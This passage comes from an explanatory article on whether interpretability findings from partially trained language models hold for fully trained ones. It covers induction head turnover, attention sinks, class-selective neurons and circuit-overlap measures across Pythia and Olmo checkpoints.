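# Do interpretability findings on partially trained models hold for fully trained ones?

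## What it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. Most studies examine one saved copy of one model, often one that took less compute to produce, such as an early checkpoint from a long training run, the result of a short run, or a small model that stands in for a large one. A finding carries over if it also holds for the fully trained model. Whether it does depends partly on exactly what the researcher claimed.

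### Training and checkpoints

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, using adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A small research model has millions of weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Each training step feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Programmers write this procedure but not the grammar or facts that the model learns from it, so researchers have to investigate the trained model to find out what it learned.

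*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical research training run. Each step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in total, and the run lasts 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. During the run, the training program saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights at one moment. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can run it as a model.

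"Fully trained" can mean several things, because developers usually split training into stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to adapt the model to long documents. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on contrasting pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. A study's "final model" may come from the end of pretraining or the end of post-training, and a finding that holds at the end of pretraining may not hold after the later stages.

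Many developers anneal a model at the end of pretraining, lowering the learning rate toward zero so that the weights settle. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) annealed OLMoE over the last 100 billion of its 5.1 trillion training tokens. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) found that 1,000 annealing steps raised the scores of an OLMo model that had already trained on 2.46 trillion tokens. So a checkpoint from just before annealing can differ noticeably from the finished model, although the two have trained on almost the same amount of text.

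### Why researchers use cheap copies

Money is the main reason. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the price at $2.75 million, using a recipe they had already worked out. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes all the Olmo models, reports that pretraining a model with 275 million parameters takes about a day on a single eight-chip machine. Anyone who wants to train the same model ten times, or to change the data and see what changes inside the model, will use inexpensive training runs like this one.

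A developer who wants to correct a training run has to spot problems before the run ends, when only partially trained checkpoints are available.

Copies trained with less compute lack many skills, and researchers can't find the mechanism behind a skill in a model that doesn't have it. Ettinger and colleagues used small models to make their design decisions and had to work around the fact that such models can score no better than chance on some tasks. According to Ai2, even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

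### Model families with public checkpoints

Companies that release a model usually release only the fully trained version. A few groups also publish checkpoints from earlier in training, and nearly everything known about whether findings carry over in language models comes from their releases.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was built for this purpose. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, each once on a large English text collection called the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. All the models read their data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints: one of the random starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The close spacing at the start matters because a good deal happens early in training. Pythia has since added smaller models, down to 14 million parameters. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025),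 a study of how models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, ran all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs, so five of the sizes now have ten runs each. These runs differ in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance choices.

The Olmo models are larger or were trained on far more text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 64 small subnetworks, and a component called the router picks eight of them for each token, so most of the weights are unused for any given token.

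| Family | Parameters | Training length in tokens | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion, later also 14 million | about 300 billion | 154 per model | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | at least 2 trillion | hundreds | Groeneveld and colleagues |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion, 1.3 billion active per token | 5.1 trillion | every 5,000 steps | Muennighoff and colleagues |
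| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | from intermediate stages | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion, then the later stages | all stages | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, then the later stages | 1,707 across five sizes | Ai2 |

A final Pythia model was trained on about a twentieth as much text as a final Olmo 3 model, so an amount of training that counts as late in one model family may count as early in another.

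### Parts of a model and ways of testing them

Nearly all these models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and a transformer consists of layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, with each layer adding to what the earlier ones wrote. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. For instance, after "The capital of France is", a head may carry information about "France" to the last position, where the model has to produce the next token. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L13H7 is head 7 in layer 13.

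A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for the model's behavior on one task. Barez and colleagues define it as part of the network's full wiring diagram. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and the edges are the routes by which information flows between them. The algorithm is the sequence of steps the circuit carries out, regardless of which components perform them.

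Most of the evidence about circuits comes from two tests. Ablation removes or neutralizes a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and measures how much worse the model performs. Path patching tests a single route between two components. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say the one about France and the same sentence about Spain, and replaces the signal along that route in the France run with the signal from the Spain run. If the answer moves from "Paris" toward "Madrid", the route carried the information. Both tests can mislead because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one (the "hydra effect"), so a small drop in performance under ablation does not prove that the component was unused.

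A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognizable thing, such as the past tense. In the smallest of the original Pythia models, the activity at one position is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space. Saying that the past tense lies along a certain direction means that past-tense sentences move the point that way. In addition to this correlation, Barez and colleagues ask that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the behavior associated with the concept.

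A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's internal activity. It learns a rule that separates many examples of the activity by their labels, such as "past tense" and "not past tense". A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Six kinds of claim

"We understood this at an early checkpoint" can mean quite different things, and it helps to distinguish them. The last column of the table below illustrates each kind of claim with a restaurant kitchen that someone observed in its opening week.

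| Kind of claim | About a language model | About a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It puts a plural verb after a plural subject. | It can serve an omelette. |
| Order of learning | It learned common word pairs before long-distance grammar. | The cooks mastered omelettes before soufflés. |
| Algorithm | To continue a repeated phrase, it finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next. | Whisk the eggs, melt the butter, pour, fold. |
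| Named component | Head L13H7 does the copying. | Ana, at the second stove, does the folding. |
| Feature direction | The past tense lies along this direction in layer 6. | A red slip on the order rail means an allergy. |
| Measuring tool | This probe detects the past tense. | An inspector counts the red slips to find out how many guests have allergies. |

Later in training, different components may take over a job that the model still does by the same algorithm. After this change, called turnover, claims about the model's ability and algorithm remain true, but a claim that a particular head does the job becomes false. The model may also come to represent a feature differently and use the old representation for something else. A probe trained on the earlier checkpoint will then still return a value, but that value will no longer measure the feature, and nothing in the output will reveal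 the error.

Order of learning differs from the other five because it concerns the training run itself. If a model learned word pairs before grammar, later training cannot change that. But the same order may not hold in other runs, with other model sizes or data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) addresses that problem by comparing nine models from several families, between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. It leaves out the smallest Pythia models because they perform too poorly, and it covers only the first trillion tokens of training, though the longer runs continue well past that point.

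### Measuring overlap

For claims about named components, researchers usually compare the set of components found at an early checkpoint with the set found in the final model. For example, a circuit might consist of 10 heads at the early checkpoint and 6 in the final model, with 4 heads in both.

Recall is the share of the final circuit's heads that the early analysis had already found, which here is 4 of 6, or 67%. Jaccard overlap is the number of heads the two circuits share, divided by the number in either. The circuits contain 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 different heads, so the Jaccard overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. The match therefore looks better by recall than by Jaccard overlap. Recall is useful for checking whether the early circuit contains the important final heads, but it ignores the six early heads that turned out not to matter later. An early "circuit" that included every head in the model would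 score 100%. Jaccard overlap counts extra heads against the match, but it is also limited by any difference in size between the circuits. Even if all 6 final heads had been among the early 10, the overlap would have been only 0.6.

One baseline is the overlap expected by chance. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Two random sets of 10 and 6 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average (10 × 6 / 144), so four shared heads is far more than chance would produce.

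The opposite baseline, the overlap to expect when nothing has changed, is harder to get and at least as important. Even then the overlap would fall below 1.0, because methods for finding circuits score each component and apply a cutoff, and components near the cutoff drop in and out with tiny changes in the weights or a different sample of test sentences. One way to estimate this noise floor is to measure the overlap between two neighboring checkpoints late in training, when the model has hardly changed. If neighbors overlap by 0.9, then an overlap of 0.33 between early and late checkpoints is real turnover. If neighbors overlap by only 0.4, then 0.33 is close to what the method gives for two nearly identical models, and most of the apparent change in the circuit comes from the method. (The 0.9 and 0.4 are invented for illustration.) When the model is changing fast, even neighboring checkpoints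 may really differ, so it is better to run the method twice on one checkpoint with fresh test sentences.

Runs with different seeds, such as those in *PolyPythias*, can show whether an ability or an algorithm is typical of a kind of model. Because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, L13H7 in one run has no special tie to L13H7 in another, so comparing runs cannot confirm that a particular head matters.

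### Two starting views

One view is that analyzing a model at one point in training also tells researchers about earlier and later points. This is plausible because training changes the weights by small amounts, each checkpoint develops from the one before, and there is no obvious reason for training to remove a mechanism that already lowers prediction error. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the router in OLMoE settles into its final routing patterns early in pretraining. The best-known support in language models comes from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed task circuits over the course of training in the Pythia models. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that the high-level mechanisms stay consistent while the neurons involved fluctuate considerably.

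Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and used it to predict the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This is good evidence that benchmark performance is predictable across model sizes, but it isn't evidence that findings about attention heads or features carry over.

Naomi Saphra, a researcher on training dynamics, set out the other view in a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. The title is her name for studying only the final state of a model and ignoring how it got there. She compares this to biology before Darwin, when people explained an animal's traits by inventing a purpose for them. A tidy pattern in a finished network may have lost a function it had earlier, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function, but researchers are tempted to invent a purpose for it too.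 In Saphra's account, interventions help but do not fully solve the problem, because they put the network into states it never enters in normal use, where its behavior can be erratic.

One of her examples uses training history to choose between two explanations. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar internal representations. The model may be representing grammar, or the words in a phrase like "football match" may simply occur together often. Both explanations fit the finished model. The training history supports the grammar explanation, because models learn local patterns first and then learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

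Saphra accepts that studying the finished model alone is enough for simple claims, for example that a certain neuron is active when a certain property is present. She also says that observing training cannot replace experiments for causal claims. She suggests running the same analysis on several checkpoints to see whether the interpretation still makes sense.

The 2026 position paper, which Saphra co-authored, turns this advice into a research program for the whole field. It treats models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and aims to explain why a model developed a behavior, whereas most interpretability work studies how the finished model produces it. Biderman and colleagues conclude from the Pythia circuits that if the participating neurons keep changing, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is a description at the wrong level, and researchers should look for the level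 at which the description stays true. They also warn that in a variety of settings even the high-level mechanism differs between training runs, which the more optimistic view tends to leave out. Some interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time), give plausible-looking results even on networks with random weights. An easy control they point to is checking whether a result already appears at step 0, before training, since the model cannot have learned it if so.

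The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both accept the Pythia result, and neither thinks that a named neuron is a safe thing to bet on. Where they part is over the default. On the optimistic view a researcher may assume that an analysis extends along the run until something shows otherwise. For Saphra and her co-authors the extension itself needs evidence, and so does any claim about what a component is for. The position paper also has evidence that cuts the other way: it cites earlier work on memorized text in which a model's own intermediate checkpoints predicted what the final model would memorize better than smaller, fully trained models did. If a researcher must use a cheap copy, an unfinished version of the right model may be a better choice than a finished version of the wrong one, at least for that question. (Short runs and other replicas raise problems of their own.)

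### Class-selective neurons

The position paper's main example of a misleading structure comes from image recognition. Networks that classify photographs contain class-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one class, such as a single breed of dog, and weakly to the rest. Several studies had shown that removing these neurons from a finished network has little effect on accuracy and sometimes improves it, even though they look like what an interpretability researcher hopes to find. That left open why they form.

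Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer in the course of training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), and after every epoch they computed a selectivity index for each neuron:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

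Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest has an index of 0.8, and a neuron that is equally active for all classes has an index of 0.

Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell quickly and leveled off in the early and intermediate layers, but it stayed high in the last block of layers. The researchers then ablated neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from ablating neurons in random order. Removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later. This effect was clear in two of the three early and intermediate blocks and weaker in the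 third.

A causal test added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective, for the early and intermediate layers only. When a strong penalty applied from the start, the network was clearly less accurate. When the same penalty began at epoch 5, after the spike in selectivity had passed, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. Starting the penalty at epoch 1 was also nearly harmless, so any contribution from the selective neurons comes in the first epoch. Raising selectivity above its natural level did not help.

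Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers of a fully trained network are a vestige of the start of training. They speculate that the network behaves almost like a linear function at that stage, so all its layers learn the same crude shortcuts, and the later layers rely on what the earlier ones have learned.

The penalty experiment is the strongest evidence here, because the same disturbance did great harm early in training and almost none later. But other disturbances also harm young networks. Achille and colleagues (2018) did permanent damage by corrupting labels early in training, so part of the harm may come from disturbing a young network in any way. When the researchers switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs, which suggests that early selectivity greatly helps learning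 but may not be essential. And although selective neurons mattered more early in training than late, removing random neurons from the early and intermediate layers did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, including the earliest.

The finding also covers less of the network than the position paper's short summary implies. Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons in general as a remnant of early training. But in the last block of ResNet-50, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, as one would expect in layers that determine the predicted class. Neurons that respond to one class can therefore be leftovers in one part of the network and useful in another, and telling these cases apart took ablation at several points in training, not just the selectivity index. Ranadive and colleagues caution that their result may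 not extend to networks trained on text.

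## Induction heads form early, but the heads doing the job change

Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text, are among the language model components that researchers have followed most closely through training. If a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Researchers write this pattern as A B ... A → B. The head works for any A and B, even two tokens that never appeared side by side in the training data, so it is carrying out an algorithm rather than looking up a memorized pair.

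### How the mechanism works

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. Both are lists of numbers, and the head takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Induction needs two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and copies what it finds. The activity at "Dursley" now also contains the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
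2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Mrs". Because of step 1, the key at "Dursley" matches.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which makes the model more likely to produce it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains why induction heads need more than one layer. A head with no earlier head to build on can compare only the two tokens themselves, and nothing about the word "Dursley" indicates that "Mrs" came before it in this story. The paper also describes a second route, observed in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" back to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. This route depends on GPT-2 adding position information to the channel that all layers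 share.

The three steps appear in a fixed order, at least in a very simple model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer in which the whole mechanism depends on three adjustable numbers, one per step. They proved that these numbers always emerge in the same order if all weights start at zero.

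Larger models depend on previous-token heads too. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed the eight or nine most specialized previous-token heads from three fully trained models with about a billion active parameters each. Accuracy on a test of repeated pairs fell from 1–5% to 0–0.3%. Even intact models score low because the test uses random tokens, and they seldom rank the right one first.

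### The phase change

Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 34 transformers throughout training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. To identify induction heads, they showed each model the same sequence of random tokens twice, so memorized phrases could not help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time, and if its output made that token more likely.

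"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared induction heads with a broad measure of in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text. The measure is how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) before about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 nats, which means the model gave the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. The difference stayed near that level for the rest of training, in small and large models alike.

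Induction heads formed within the same window in every model with more than one layer. The loss curve also had a small bump there, the only place where it didn't flatten steadily. The researchers called this a phase change, and in their large models it came 1 to 2% of the way through training. As one would expect from induction heads, the models got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because the name had appeared before. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

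Two things happening at the same time need not be cause and effect, so the team also changed the architecture. In an ordinary head the key at position *j* comes from that position alone. They mixed in the key from the position before:

new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Training sets the mixing weight *s*, between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a head the result of step 1 without any head having to compute it. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The team also found that removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

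Barez and colleagues point out that an ablation on a finished model shows that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation caused the ability to develop. The altered keys give better evidence on that question, though mainly for small models. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints each, no ablations, and mostly correlations. They also cautioned that late in training the score could stay at 0.4 while what produces it changes, and they considered their case stronger at the phase change than for the finished model.

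### Following individual heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks individual heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE from early checkpoints to the end of pretraining. The abstract lists ten checkpoints per model, spaced closely at the start and widely later, but the limitations section lists only eight for OLMoE.

At each checkpoint, Xu ran 2,000 passages of 256 tokens, each containing random filler, a random pair A B, more filler, and A again. Xu then computed a selectivity score for each head by dividing its attention from the last A to B by its average attention to the other positions. A head that attends evenly everywhere scores 1. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores at least 50, which in a passage of this length means that about a sixth to a fifth of its attention from the last A goes to B. This threshold is far above noise, since 99% of scores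 for randomly chosen target positions in Pythia were below about 2 at all five checkpoints Xu tried.

Early checkpoints have high recall, meaning they already contain most of the final circuit's heads. Pythia had two of its three final heads at about 6 billion tokens (2% of training), and OLMo had two of three at 10 billion (0.3%). Xu reports that OLMoE reached two thirds at 41 billion tokens (0.8%), though the fraction must be approximate because its final circuit has four heads.

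The Jaccard overlap between the first circuit and the final one is much lower, at 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Both results can be true, as Pythia shows. Five of its heads passed the screen at 6 billion tokens. Two of them are in the final circuit, three faded, and one new head joined later. The two circuits therefore share two of six heads, which gives the overlap of 0.33.

OLMo reached the same overlap differently. Its first circuit was a single head, which stayed, and two others joined it. At least one other head must have joined and later dropped out, because three or more heads passed at 23 billion tokens, but one of the final three passed only at the last checkpoint.

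| Head | Model | Selectivity in first circuit | Selectivity at the end | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Pythia | 172 | 182 | stayed |
| L5H7 | Pythia | 164 | about 50 | faded, became an attention sink |
| L7H0 | Pythia | did not pass | 113 | joined late |
| L7H15 | OLMoE | 165 | 3 | faded, now detects repeated tokens |
| L6H1 | OLMoE | 156 | 1 | faded, now detects repeated tokens |
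| L10H2 | OLMoE | 59 | 20 | faded, became an attention sink |
| L9H8 | OLMoE | 25 | 165 | joined late |
| L12H8 | OLMo | 1 | 56 | joined late |

These circuits are so small that adding or removing one head changes the overlap considerably. But the choice of cutoff does not explain the turnover in heads. Overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu tried cutoffs from 30 to 100, and the two strongest early heads in OLMoE lost nearly all their selectivity.

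There is also some evidence on what the screen returns when a model hardly changes. In the companion paper, Xu examined a 124-million-parameter model in the style of GPT-2 before and after it trained on a new collection of web text, for about half a billion tokens. The same five heads passed both times, an overlap of 1.00. Another model in that paper, with 51 million parameters, learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a story. The four heads responsible at step 800, when it had just learned the task, were still responsible at step 10,000, where removing them cut accuracy from 99.5% to 17%. So turnover isn't inevitable. (Five more copies of the 51-million-parameter model, with other random seeds, learned the task with other sets of heads.)

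Redundancy probably lets a model switch induction heads without losing the skill. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a small matching task and found several induction heads whose contributions added up. The strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the others together reached about 98% without it. Each induction head could draw on more than one previous-token head, so the connections between the layers were also redundant.

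It would help to know at an early checkpoint which heads will last. Xu also tracked the participation ratio, which measures how varied a head's output is across the 2,000 passages:

PR = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the output's variation that lies along direction *i*. A head that writes the same thing for every passage has a ratio near 1, and one that writes along 20 directions equally has a ratio of 20. In Pythia's L4H4, the ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 by half a billion tokens, before the head passed the induction screen at 6 billion. The ratio is therefore a useful early sign that a head is specializing. But it also rose in the heads that later faded, and fell only as they lost the pattern, so it doesn't predict which heads will fade.

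### Whether the turnover is real

A head can stop attending to B and still help predict it. To test for this, Xu ablated groups of heads at the checkpoint with the first circuit and at the end of training, and measured the change in accuracy on the repeated pairs. For comparison, Xu ablated random heads from the same layers, in four to eight draws.

In Pythia, removing the three heads that would later fade lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint. At the end of training, removing them changed accuracy by +0.3 points, no more than removing random heads did, so they were no longer part of the circuit. All three had become attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is.

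OLMoE looked different at first. Removing its faded heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points early in training and still lowered it by 4.0 points at the end, when the model's accuracy was only 4.8%. Testing the heads one at a time explained the remaining loss. L10H2 had become a sink, and removing it now lowered accuracy by just 0.3 points. L6H1 had almost no induction selectivity left, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, which was 5.5 standard deviations more than the loss from removing random heads. Both L6H1 and L7H15 had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from the current token to an earlier copy of the same token.

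OLMoE's L3H15 also supports this reading. It detected repeated tokens from the first checkpoint to the last, but its induction score never rose above 1. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. The induction screen would never have found this head, so the screen misses part of the circuit even in a finished model.

Xu, citing Olsson and colleagues, describes detecting the earlier copy as a step of the induction algorithm. This fits the route they describe in GPT-2, but OLMoE can't use that route in the same form because it encodes position inside the attention computation instead of adding it to the shared channel. The ablations show that duplicate-token heads matter, but how they help is still unknown. Only OLMoE had heads that gradually took on this role.

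The finished models get only 1 to 5% of the random pairs right, so losing a few points removes nearly all of the ability, and removing heads sometimes raises accuracy. When Xu removed random sets of heads from the layers that contain Pythia's induction heads, accuracy rose from 4% to an average of 8%, and in one case to 36%. Comparing with several random sets guards against this, but small effects in Pythia are still weak evidence. Only OLMoE was also tested on ordinary text. At positions where the next token had already appeared, removing its four final induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

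The same numbers suggest that the ability changed too. An early Pythia that loses 10.2 points must have had an accuracy of at least 10.2%, and the finished model scores 4.05%. OLMoE shows a similar drop. Xu concludes that the capability is stable while the heads change, which is fair if it means that the model can still do induction. On random tokens, though, both models apparently got worse at it. (Some small transformers lose in-context learning altogether with longer training, a case that has its own section.)

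### Attention sinks

Heads that turn into sinks are part of a much larger change. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful must still attend somewhere, usually to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation by showing that models of up to a billion parameters did not form sinks when they used a version of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks help by keeping a model from blending information from different tokens too much.

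Xu counted a head as a sink if the first token got at least 30 times as much of its attention as an average position. In OLMo, it took about 11 times as many training tokens for half the heads to become sinks as for the first induction heads to form, and in OLMoE it took about 21 times as many.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
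| Half of all heads are sinks | between 80 and 300 billion | by 264 billion | by 419 billion |
| Share of sinks about 2% into training | 11% | 0% | 42% |
| Share of sinks at the end | 58% | 81% | 76% |

In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, with no checkpoint studied in between. In the other two models, it rose gradually. Sinks first appeared in the middle layers, and the first two layers never had any. Unlike induction heads, sinks never lost their role in any of the three models.

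The gap for OLMoE may be larger than the table shows. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) puts the formation of induction heads between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, but OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. Its "first" circuit is therefore only the earliest observable one, and any turnover before that checkpoint can't be seen. In Pythia, the first sinks and the first induction heads appear at the same checkpoint, so we can't tell which began first.

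Training data could explain the difference between OLMo's and OLMoE's sink curves just as well as architecture. Xu describes them as the two models trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, and attributes the difference to architecture. But AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists a different collection, Dolma 1.7, as this OLMo model's training data. This discrepancy doesn't affect the timings.

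A head can also be a sink on one text and an induction head on another. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that induction heads attend to the first token on ordinary text and look like pure sinks, but put 84 to 93% of their attention on the matching position when the text begins to repeat. Xu's passages do contain a repeat, so the lack of one can't explain why a head stays on the first token there. Even then, some heads do both jobs. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, L11H14 attends mainly to the first token, yet removing it alone halved accuracy on the repeated pairs.

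An analysis of attention at an early checkpoint can therefore be accurate and still miss what most heads end up doing. At 52 billion tokens, OLMo had already formed induction heads but had no attention sinks, though four out of five of its heads later became sinks.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is an unusual measure of in-context learning. Most people use the term to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model completes a new one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that few-shot learning depends mainly on heads other than induction heads.

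Earlier research had discovered function vectors, patterns of activity that represent a task, such as "give the capital". If a researcher adds one to the model's activity, the model carries out the task without any examples. Function vector heads are the attention heads that produce these patterns. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts:

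score = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

A high score means that the head's output alone does much to restore the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap. Still, heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other, which had confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did considerable harm.

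The results differed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three other models. So the earlier finding holds for the loss difference but not for few-shot learning in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, so a study of that model alone would not have shown the difference.

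Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 11% of the way through training, and kept getting stronger until the end. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head that finished as an induction head had earlier been a function vector head.

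Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be an easier mechanism that helps a head learn the harder function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. That doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. But then function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them greatly harmed performance. For future work, they suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form, which would be a more direct test.

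The evidence that the heads change roles is how two scores change during training, which is weaker than Xu's ablations early and late in training. But it raises a possibility that Xu's test could not detect. Xu's passages of random tokens contain no task to infer, so a head that appears inactive on them, attending to the first token, might still be active when the prompt contains worked examples.

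### Stopping at 2% of training

A researcher who had only the Pythia checkpoint at 6 billion tokens would have been right that the model can continue a repeated pair, and probably right about the algorithm. Induction heads attend to the same position in the finished model, and they still depend on previous-token heads. (OLMoE gives a little more reason for doubt, since two strong induction heads there moved to detecting repeated tokens, and the division of labor may have shifted with them.)

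The list of heads would have been less reliable, because only two of its five heads are in the final circuit. L5H7 would have looked almost as important as L4H4, with a selectivity of 164 against 172, and nothing Xu measured at that point would have distinguished them. The list would also have missed L7H0, so anyone who later used it to switch off induction in the finished model would have removed three heads that no longer contribute and left one of the three main ones running.

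In finished models above a billion parameters, few-shot learning depends mostly on function vector heads. At 2% of training, Pythia's induction heads are in place and its few-shot accuracy has begun to rise with them, but the heads that will become function vector heads won't take on that role for thousands more steps. Someone studying only that checkpoint would naturally conclude that induction heads produce few-shot learning. That may be true at 2%, but the most serious mistake would have been to assume it also holds for the finished models.

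## Four task circuits tracked through the Pythia models

An induction head is one kind of component that helps with many tasks. A circuit for a particular task combines several kinds of head in sequence, so later training could change it in more places. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four such circuits through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining. Their study is the strongest published case that findings carry over to fully trained models, and they suggest that this is true of findings from both earlier and later checkpoints.

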